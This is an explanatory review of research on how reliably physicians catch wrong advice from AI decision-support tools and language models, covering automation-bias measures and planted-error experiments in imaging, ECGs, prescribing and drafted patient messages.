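# How reliably domain experts catch wrong advice from AI assistants

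## What counts as catching wrong advice, and how is it measured?

A decision support system is software that advises a professional but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use such systems to mark suspicious areas on mammograms, interpret electrocardiograms and warn of dangerous prescriptions. Physicians now also ask questions of language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which answer in fluent text. All of these systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a qualified person who checks the output and rejects what is wrong. The US health research agency AHRQ describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to "AI reviewer", and warns that people are not always effective or consistent at reviewing. Researchers have tested this safeguard more thoroughly in medicine than in other fields, mostly by deliberately giving physicians false advice and recording how they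 respond.

*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted electrocardiographs' false readings of atrial fibrillation and some patients received needless treatment. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes, so physicians often treat it with blood thinners. If a physician accepts that reading when the tracing shows a normal rhythm with a few extra beats, the patient may end up on a drug that can cause bleeding and will do no good.

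To give this patient the right care, the physician has to notice that the tracing does not match the text, reject the text, and identify the actual rhythm. The physician can fail at any of these steps. They may never look at the tracing, or may look at it without taking in what it shows. They may see the mismatch but defer to the machine, thinking it has probably detected something subtle. Or they may correctly reject atrial fibrillation but settle on another wrong diagnosis.

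*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes between noticing wrong advice and rejecting it. In weak automation bias, people follow a system without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach. In strong automation bias, they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. The two plausibly need different remedies, since making the tracing easier to read may help someone who did not look at it but does little for someone who looked and still deferred.

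### Terms, and where they come from

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, such as prescribing the blood thinner. An omission error is failing to do something needed because the system did not mention it, as when the software prints "normal" over a tracing that shows atrial fibrillation and the physician sends the patient home. Either mistake counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. A physician who follows a wrong reading that nothing in the record contradicts has made a mistake, but Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias.

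An override is any decision against the system's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. A needless override is one made against right advice. Anchoring is the influence of an early answer on later judgement. It can lead a physician to build the whole diagnosis around the system's suggestion, or to stick with a first impression and reject a correct suggestion.

Most of this vocabulary comes from aviation. In a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick later ran a cleaner comparison with 80 students on a basic flight simulator, where half had a computer that announced events and half had only the gauges. Both groups knew that the gauges were always right, and the students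 with the computer knew that the computer was not. Aviation Today, in *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), reported that when the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed 41% of such events, while those without it missed 3%. When the computer prompted students to do something that the gauges contradicted, they erred about 65% of the time. Medicine had already adopted other practices from flight safety, including surgical checklists and simulation training, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI* by Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026). Researchers on clinical software then adopted the term automation bias, along with its two kinds of error.

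### How researchers test it

Some trials give one group of physicians right advice and another group wrong advice on the same cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial randomly assigned them to see a language model's suggestions either unmodified or with serious errors inserted in three of the six cases. Random assignment makes this design well suited to testing whether wrong advice leads to worse decisions than right advice, but it doesn't show what the physicians would have decided without advice.

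Other researchers ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. Psychologists who study advice-taking call this a judge-advisor system, and most experiments now use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them recorded an answer before the advice appeared. This makes it easier to tell whether the advice caused an error. If a physician wrote down "normal rhythm", saw the AI's wrong suggestion of "atrial fibrillation" and changed the answer, the advice very probably caused the mistake. But in many clinics the advice appears beside the case from the start, so nobody forms an independent opinion first. Committing to an answer may also make people defend it, so they would seem more resistant to bad advice than they normally are. And some people might change their answers on a second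 look even without advice. These experiments also provide limited evidence about experts, because 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers.

In a planted-error study, researchers insert known errors into the advice and count how many of them people catch. The study can take either of the forms above, or add a condition with no advice. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 medical students in their final two years prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines contained one drug that the patient should never receive. The software gave a correct alert for three patients, did no checking for another three, and for the rest missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. Students made a commission error if they left out the safe drug and an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous one. A panel of doctors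 and pharmacists helped write the cases so that nobody could reasonably dispute which drug was wrong, and the students could open a standard drug reference with one click.

The great strength of planting errors is that the correct answers are carefully established, whereas in ordinary practice the truth often emerges late or never. The weakness is that the researchers choose both the errors and their frequency. The catch rate will be high for crude errors and low for subtle ones, whoever the experts are. The frequency also tends to be unrealistic. Sánchez points to a mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than radiologists would see from a system in clinical use. A catch rate from such a study therefore describes how experts handle those errors at that frequency, with no patient at risk, and may not hold in clinical practice.

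### The measures

The simplest measure is the catch rate, the share of cases with wrong advice in which the expert's final decision does not adopt it. If *W* is the number of cases with wrong advice and *N* the number of those in which the final decision departs from the advice, then

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{N}{W}$$

A low catch rate can mean quite different things. Perhaps the advice talked the expert out of a right answer. Perhaps the expert would have made the same mistake alone and the system merely agreed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that separates these situations, and both need a recorded first answer:

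$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\sum_i CSR_i}{\sum_i IA_i} \qquad\qquad \text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\sum_i CAIR_i}{\sum_i CA_i}$$

Here *IA* is 1 for each case in which the expert was first right and the advice was wrong, and *CSR* is 1 if the expert's final answer in such a case was still right. *CA* is 1 for each case in which the expert was first wrong and the advice was right, and *CAIR* is 1 if the expert's final answer in such a case was right. All four are 0 otherwise. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that experts kept despite wrong advice, and relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that they corrected after right advice. Both run from 0 to 1, and an ideal user of advice would score 1 on each. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used both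 measures in a study of physicians answering dermatology questions, where advice corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right answers wrong.

An invented example shows how the measures relate to each other and how an average can hide harm. A physician judges 100 cases, first alone and then with a system whose advice is right in 90 and wrong in 10.

| | Cases | Right alone | Right with advice |
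|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 90 | 63 | 81 |
| Advice wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 84 |

Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 84%, but on the ten cases with wrong advice it falls from 70% to 30%. Where the advice was right, the physician corrected 18 of 27 initial mistakes, so relative AI reliance is 18/27, or 67%. Where the advice was wrong, the physician kept 3 of 7 initially correct answers, so relative self-reliance is 3/7, or 43%. Suppose that in one of the other three cases with wrong advice the physician kept a different wrong diagnosis, and in the other two ended up with the system's. The final decision then differs from the wrong advice in 4 of the 10 cases. The catch rate is therefore 40%, higher than the 30% accuracy, because it includes the case where the physician rejected the system's diagnosis but was still wrong.

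The average looks good because wrong advice is rare. In this example, right advice adds 20 percentage points of accuracy to the cases it touches and wrong advice takes away 40, so if the physician's habits stayed the same, advice would raise average accuracy as long as less than a third of it was wrong. The same pattern appeared among students in Skitka's flight simulator study, described in *Automation*, her report to NASA. Out of 100 events, students with the computer handled an average of 88.67 correctly, and students without it handled 83.68. On the six events that the computer failed to announce, students with it missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed 0.18.

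### Discernment and reluctance

A high catch rate isn't enough to make an expert a useful reviewer, since an expert who rejects all advice catches every error but is no use. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating the expert's discernment from their general reluctance to take advice. It assumes that each piece of advice arouses some degree of suspicion in the expert, on average more when the advice is wrong, and that the expert rejects any advice that arouses more suspicion than a certain threshold. Discernment is how far apart wrong and right advice lie on the scale of suspicion. Reluctance depends on where the threshold sits, with a lower threshold meaning that the expert rejects more advice, both right and wrong.

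If *H* is the catch rate and *F* the rate of needless overrides, the standard index of discernment is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a bell curve. (The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong advice.) The physician in the example caught 40% of wrong advice and needlessly overrode 9 of 90 pieces of right advice, or 10%, which makes *d′* about 1.0. Suppose a warning now makes the physician warier but no more discerning. If the catch rate rises to 60%, needless overrides must rise to about 22%. That is 2 more errors caught, at the price of about 11 more pieces of good advice thrown away. Catching 60% while needless overrides stay at 10% would take a *d′* of about 1.5, and with it a better eye for which advice is bad.

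In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When participants who received plain advice were initially right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 72% of the time (their relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues take this as a sign that participants could tell when advice was wrong. But these participants also kept their answer in 70% of the cases where they were wrong and the advice was right (a relative AI reliance of 30%). Because the two rates are so close, they show stubbornness and hardly any discernment.

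Measures to improve reliance can have the same problem. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to adopt right advice than people who saw only lists of features, but they were also less likely to keep right answers than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept advice in general, rather than better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

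### Why a group without advice matters

Suppose researchers ran the invented example as a trial with two groups, one receiving only right advice and the other only wrong advice, on cases of equal difficulty. The groups would score 90% and 30%. Physicians working without advice score 70%, so the 60-point gap between the groups would combine a 40-point loss from wrong advice with a 20-point gain from right advice.

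Lyell and colleagues included a condition without alerts. Students missed the dangerous drug in 8.3% of scenarios with correct alerts, 49.1% with no alerts, and 77.8% with incorrect alerts. Of the almost 70-point gap between correct and incorrect alerts, about 41 points were therefore the benefit of correct alerts and about 29 were the harm from incorrect ones. The trial of 44 physicians that Sánchez describes can't separate the two effects, because everyone in it had access to advice. As long as right advice helps at all, comparing it with wrong advice overstates the harm of wrong advice. Measuring the overstatement requires either a group working without advice or a record of each participant's answer before seeing the advice.

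## How often do physicians follow wrong advice on images, tracings and prescriptions?

### Mammograms

In breast screening, a specialist reader examines mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. AI software can help by marking suspicious areas. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested what happens when the marks are wrong in *Automation bias in action* (*Radiology*, July 2026). Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The researchers picked the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them, leaving a cancer unmarked in 14 and marking something harmless in the other 14.

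The readers detected a median of 71% of the 14 unmarked cancers when working alone and 39% when using the AI.

False marks did not lower readers' accuracy. Readers working alone correctly cleared a median of 21% of the 14 cancer-free women, and with the AI they cleared 39%. The images were evidently hard, since readers working alone wanted to recall most of the women. The software gives each mark a suspicion score out of 100 and displays those that score 10 or more, so some marks have very low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scoring 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something on it when they worked alone, and two did so with the AI. A low score may have reassured some readers that the shadow they were worried about was harmless.

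The median catch rate was 39% for both unmarked cancers and false marks. This was 32 percentage points lower than readers managed alone for unmarked cancers, and 18 points higher for false marks.

The eye-tracking gives some idea of how the cancers slipped through. The eye takes in detail during fixations, which are brief pauses on one spot. On the unmarked cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues put this down to "reduced search effort", in a passage that Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. On the false marks, each fixation was slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, which they interpret as a quicker and more superficial look. (AuntMinnie gives these durations for the unmarked cancers, but the researchers' own abstract gives them for the false marks.)

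The AI probably shows nothing where the tumour is, so the reader searches that tissue less carefully and misses the tumour. That would be weak automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, because the reader doesn't take in contrary evidence that is on the screen. An earlier eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), fits this account. Radiologists with AI support detected cancer more accurately overall, and they spent more fixation time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI has marked the right area, but a tumour elsewhere gets less attention than it would have without the AI.

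But the changes in gaze were small. Readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second on the unmarked cancers, while their sensitivity nearly halved. An average over a whole case also can't show whether a reader looked at the tumour. It would also include any reader who looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

The order of the readings may also have affected the results, because everyone read the cases alone first and with the AI second, and nobody read them twice without it. In the second round, readers flagged fewer of the unmarked cancers and fewer of the healthy women with false marks, so part of the lost sensitivity could come from a general reluctance to recall anyone. Hall reports that gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which is evidence against this explanation because a general change of habit should have shown up everywhere.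 However, the cases that would look most like a missed cancer to the reader are those the AI rightly left clear, and the set contained only six of these, too few to tell whether readers relax whenever the AI finds nothing.

In another mammography experiment from 2026, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan used subtler errors. They had six breast radiologists assess 200 examinations, and secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before making their own decision, and switched to it in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it afterwards. The exact rates are uncertain because the experiment had six readers at one centre, and cancer was present in half the examinations. An earlier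 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, found larger effects. Accuracy fell from around 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on the reader's experience.

AI can raise average cancer detection in mammography while making readers more likely to miss the cancers that it misses. A week after the eye-tracking study came out, the same journal published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists, as Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*.

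### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared how physicians respond to advice presented as coming from an AI or from a colleague. The 265 participants, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, each reviewed eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a short patient history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, and two of the eight suggestions each participant saw were deliberately wrong. Some participants were told that the advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both sources as performing on a par with experts.

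Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the other physicians about 38 points. Gaube and colleagues also counted how many people rejected both wrong suggestions and how many rejected neither, from which one can work out the catch rates:

- Among radiologists, 28% rejected both and 28% rejected neither. The remaining 44% rejected one of the two, so the group caught about 50% of the wrong advice.
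- Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% rejected neither, which gives a catch rate of about 38%.

Even these figures slightly overstate the physicians' accuracy, because the researchers scored any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, although the physician's own alternative may also have been wrong. The study also had no group without advice, so the 40-point gap overstates the harm of wrong advice.

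Labeling the advice as coming from "Dr. Johnson" or "CHEST-AI" made no measurable difference to accuracy, and wrong advice misled physicians about as much under either label. Radiologists rated the quality of advice labeled as AI about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, but they relied on it just as much. Radiologists who say they distrust AI may therefore be no less likely to follow its wrong advice.

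This finding raises some doubt about how much of automation bias is due to automation. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice anchored the physicians, who then looked for features that confirmed it. They note that a physician usually asks a colleague for an opinion after looking at the case, whereas software can give one before the physician has formed a view. If that is the main cause, a hospital would gain little by persuading its staff to be more suspicious of machines in particular. The experiment can't settle this, because a name on a web page is a poor substitute for a colleague whom the physician can question. But it shows that wrong advice can mislead physicians even when they have no special faith in computers.

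Some errors were also much harder to reject than others. The gap between right and wrong advice was large for two cases that relied on well-known blind spots in chest X-rays, such as the area behind the heart and the tips of the lungs. In another case, overlapping ribs could look like a small lump, and adjusting the contrast and magnifying the image should have revealed the real problems. The physicians had a full image viewer to do this, but they were taking part in an online study meant to last 10 to 15 minutes and may have checked less than they would for a patient.

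*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) reported a much smaller loss in an experiment on skin lesions. The AI estimated how likely an image was to show each of seven kinds of pigmented lesion, including melanoma and ordinary moles. Participants diagnosed each image alone, saw the AI's estimates, and diagnosed it again. In a first round with 302 participants, more than half of them certified dermatologists, the AI raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%.

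In a second round with 155 participants, the researchers altered the AI's advice on two images in each batch of 17, rearranging its estimates so that a random wrong diagnosis came out on top. The median participant's accuracy rose 9.5 percentage points over their first answers when the estimates were unaltered, but fell 6.3 points on the altered images. Participants at every level of experience were susceptible to the wrong advice, although 65 of the 155 had used a dermatoscope, the magnifier for examining skin, for less than a year.

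Pathologists seem to face the same risk when they examine tissue under a microscope. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which an AI assistant improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. We have no comparable evidence for ultrasound because nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

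### Electrocardiograms and prescriptions

Wrong advice can affect a physician's treatment decision without changing the diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents, who are physicians in specialist training, a short case history and an electrocardiogram, and asked them to interpret the tracing and choose a treatment. Some of the residents also received a wrong computer interpretation of the tracing.

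The wrong text had no detectable effect on how residents read the tracing. Yet 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization (restoring blood flow through a blocked heart artery), compared with 10% of those who did not see it. Among residents who read the tracing as diagnostic of ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, 54% of those with the wrong text recommended the treatment, compared with 25% of those without it. Perhaps the printed text made them more certain of their reading. Southern and Arnsten conclude that researchers who examine only the interpretation will underestimate the harm from wrong text. Their estimate rests on a single electrocardiogram, so the effect could easily be larger or smaller for another tracing.

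*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) reports that people interpreted electrocardiograms better when given a single correct suggestion and substantially worse when given a single incorrect one. Their confidence had little to do with their accuracy, so asking people to double-check only when they feel unsure would miss many of these errors.

The most detailed experiment on prescribing is Lyell and colleagues' 2017 study of medical students. The students missed most of the dangerous drugs that the software failed to flag, and they also often followed its false alerts. When the software flagged a safe drug, students left it out in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts. The instructions had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them always to check the drug reference. The instructions also described the system as "highly accurate",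 but each student who completed all nine scenarios faced as many scenarios with a false alert as with a true one.

An independent pharmacist judged one of the nine planted dangerous prescriptions potentially lethal and five others serious. But the participants were students with an average age of 24, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. Without alerts, they caught only about half of the dangerous drugs. An experienced prescriber who recognised more of these drugs without help would need the alerts less and might be harder to mislead.

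In a 2014 test by Kate Goddard and colleagues, clinicians prescribed for 20 invented patients, saw advice that could be right or wrong, and could then change their prescriptions. The advice led them to correct a wrong prescription in 13.1% of cases and to replace a right one with a wrong one in 5.2%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019). Overall, they prescribed better with the advice than without it.

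Goddard took up the subject because relatively little was known about how inaccurate output affects clinicians (*Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, doctoral thesis, 2012). In a systematic review from the same year, Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt pooled the available medical experiments and estimated that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone get 40% of cases wrong, wrong advice would bring that to about 50%. Some later experiments found greater harm. Lyell's students missed 58% more dangerous drugs with wrong software than with none, and the mammography readers' median miss rate on unmarked cancers roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%.

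Reversals of correct decisions look rare by comparison. Goddard's figure was 5.2%, and *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which clinicians gave up a correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases. Such figures are small partly because of which cases they count. Goddard's 5.2% is a share of all cases, including those where wrong advice could not have overturned a right answer because the advice was right or the clinician was already wrong. The invented physician in the previous section gave up a right answer in only 4 of 100 cases, but could have done so in only 7.

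### Comparing the experiments

Wrong advice often misled physicians in both the 2026 experiments and the older ones, though the false marks on mammograms were an exception. The sizes of the effects varied widely. The table's last two columns give the share of wrong advice that participants caught and the share of the same cases that they got right without advice, unless the entry describes another measure.

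| Experiment | Participants | How much advice was wrong | With wrong advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, 2026: unmarked cancers | 10 screening readers | 28 of 60 cases, both kinds together | 39% | 71% |
| Taib and colleagues, 2026: false marks | The same readers | As above | 39% | 21% |
| Pesapane's experiment in AuntMinnieEurope, 2026: advice shown first | 6 breast radiologists | 30% of recommendations | 64% | – |
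| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | 138 radiologists | 2 of 8 cases | 50% | No such group |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | 127 internal and emergency physicians | 2 of 8 cases | 38% | No such group |
| Tschandl and colleagues, 2020 | 155 participants of mixed experience | 2 of 17 images altered | Median loss of 6.3 points | Own first answers |
| Lyell and colleagues, 2017: dangerous drug not flagged | 120 medical students | 3 of 9 scenarios, both kinds together | 22% | 51% |
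| Lyell and colleagues, 2017: safe drug flagged | The same students | As above | 36% | 93% |
| Southern and Arnsten, 2009 | 105 residents | One tracing, wrong text for some residents | 30% recommended revascularization | 10% recommended it |

Part of the variation comes from how well people do alone, because they can only lose right answers that they would otherwise have given. Without alerts, students almost always prescribed the safe drug but caught only half of the dangerous ones, so they had more right answers to lose when the alert was false. This is why false alarms lowered their accuracy by 57 points and missing alerts by 29, even though they caught a larger share of the false alarms than of the missing alerts. The skin-lesion figure is limited in a similar way, because anyone who had already misdiagnosed a sabotaged image couldn't lose anything on it, which pulls the average loss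 towards zero.

The errors also differed in how easy they were to spot. Tschandl's team put a random wrong diagnosis on top, and a dermatologist can often see at a glance that a mole is not, for example, a cluster of blood vessels. Gaube's team had several radiologists confirm that the wrong advice was plausible, and supported it with invented findings. Pesapane's errors were also subtle, only one category away from the AI's original recommendation. Radiologists often disagree by one category anyway, so some of the errors counted as caught may just reflect ordinary disagreement.

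The share of advice that was wrong probably also affects how often people follow it, although these experiments differ in too many other ways for the table to show this. That share ranged from about one in eight images in the skin-lesion batches, not counting the AI's natural mistakes, to almost half of the mammograms in the eye-tracking study. Participants who see more bad advice have more chances to become suspicious. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 reader study, cautions that test sets with many cancers may also make readers more vigilant and inflate the rate at which they correct errors. In ordinary screening nearly all women are healthy, so a reader who sees an unmarked mammogram has much better reason to expect no cancer.

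## How often do physicians follow wrong advice from language models?

A language model asked about a patient may write several paragraphs, whereas a mammography system marks an image and an electrocardiograph prints a short line above a tracing. The model's answer may include a likely diagnosis, alternatives, the findings for and against each, the tests to order next, and a drug with its dose. Any of these claims can be wrong while the rest are right. A physician can reject the model's diagnosis and still copy its wrong dose, so the catch rate depends on whether a study counts whole answers or single claims.

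Errors in such text can also be far apart. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models. They judged 1.47% of the sentences to be hallucinations, with no basis in the original record, and considered 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's care. At that rate, a reviewer reads about 67 other sentences for each hallucination. If hallucinations occur at random, a 30-sentence note has roughly a one-in-three chance of containing at least one. A better model lowers that chance, but reviewers then read more correct text between errors.

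The same evaluation found an omission rate of 3.45%. Omissions may be harder to spot because there is no false sentence to notice. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI systems that write clinical notes tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding language, which can mask what is missing.

Language models also give reasons for their advice. A physician can check a reason against the patient's record, which might expose a mistake, but a good-sounding reason might also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, some participants named fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias, and three recalled a case in which the model's output had nearly swayed them. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether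 fluent wording makes wrong advice more persuasive.

### A trial with planted errors

The trial of 44 physicians that Sánchez describes is the most direct test of wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which recruited physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients.

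Every case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o, a 2024 model). Half of the physicians received the recommendations unmodified. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, in random order. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The physicians could choose whether to read the recommendations and could also use their usual reference sources. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

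Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. Under the research plan, *Trust or Verify* (2025), participants earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, listing findings that supported or opposed each, choosing the best diagnosis and proposing sensible next steps. The total for each case was converted to a percentage.

Physicians who received advice containing errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given unmodified advice. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians who received the flawed advice also chose the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

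These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the adjusted gap on the altered cases was about 28 points, and, by the unadjusted figures, physicians given flawed advice still chose the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of those cases. Some of these physicians had presumably not read the advice, so the loss among those who did was probably larger than these averages suggest. The errors may also have affected the other three cases, because a physician who notices one error may start to doubt the good recommendations too.

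### How much of the gap is harm?

The comparison group had good advice, so the 14-point gap is larger than the harm from wrong advice alone. An earlier trial by the same team suggests that the benefit of good advice could account for much of the gap. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan with the same kind of training worked through up to six cases in 75 minutes. Those who could use GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those limited to conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

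That benefit is almost the same size as the 28-point gap on the altered cases, so the planted errors may have only removed the model's help, leaving physicians about as accurate as they would have been without AI. The comparison is too rough to establish this. The two trials had different participants, and physicians using the unmodified model scored 71% in one and 85% in the other, so the scores may not be comparable. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat the 14 points as the amount of harm.

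A Spanish experiment provides the missing comparison with consultations in which physicians couldn't see the AI's advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, its suggestions were hidden from the physician. The researchers planted no errors and studied only the mistakes the assistant made by itself.

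The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and in 29 of those (57%) the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. In the 47 consultations where the assistant was wrong but its suggestions were hidden, physicians made the same wrong diagnosis in 19 (40%). Much of the agreement therefore came from cases that misled both physicians and the model, so the 57% figure overstates how much physicians relied on the assistant. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a margin of error from a small benefit to a harm of 37 points.

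The cases were deliberately difficult, the physicians could not look anything up, and one of the researchers' listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The 40% still matters for interpreting every study of this kind, because natural errors tend to occur in deceptive cases, where a physician's independent judgement is a weaker check than it would be on an error inserted at random. A planted error may therefore be easier to catch, but it can also lower physicians' measured accuracy more, because physicians working alone would usually have got that case right.

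### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the wrong advice misled physicians much as any wrong information would, including information from a colleague. On this view, it mattered little that the false claim about a patient came from a machine. They also argue that the right goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a source as much as its accuracy warrants. A physician who simply became more suspicious of ChatGPT would lose much of the benefit seen in the earlier trial.

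The first part of this argument has some experimental support. In Gaube's study, wrong advice on chest X-rays misled physicians about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or an experienced radiologist. This is compatible with concern about AI, because a colleague's mistake usually affects a few patients, while the same mistake in a widely used model can recur in many hospitals.

Calibrated trust is hard to put into practice. A physician who knows that a model is right nine times out of ten has reason to follow it in most cases, but still doesn't know which cases it gets wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which reviewed 45 studies, found signs that clinicians' trust was appropriate across broad groups, but individual clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

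In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. When they were first right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (a relative self-reliance of 65%) and gave it up in the other 17. When they were first wrong and the model was right, they kept their answer only 36% of the time. The physicians therefore showed some discernment, while the people judging hotel reviews in Schemmer's experiment kept right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The physicians gave up right answers far more often when a citation seemed to support the model.

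Adding a group without advice to Qazi's trial would show how much harm the wrong advice did, but not whether the harm was greater because the advice came from an AI. To test that, researchers could give two groups the same wrong advice, attributing it to ChatGPT for one group and to a colleague for the other. If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, the advice should harm both groups' performance about equally. Researchers would also need two groups given correct advice, one under each label, because a label that makes people follow all advice more readily would increase both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from correct advice. Gaube's study came close to this design, but a stronger test would let physicians ask follow-up questions and have both sources defend the wrong diagnosis.

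### Errors in drafted messages

Language models also write text for physicians to send. Many American health systems use them to draft replies to the questions that patients submit online, and a physician is supposed to correct each draft before it goes out. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, four of which contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

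- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians were given four flawed AI-generated drafts and, on average, missed the errors in about two-thirds of them. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited.

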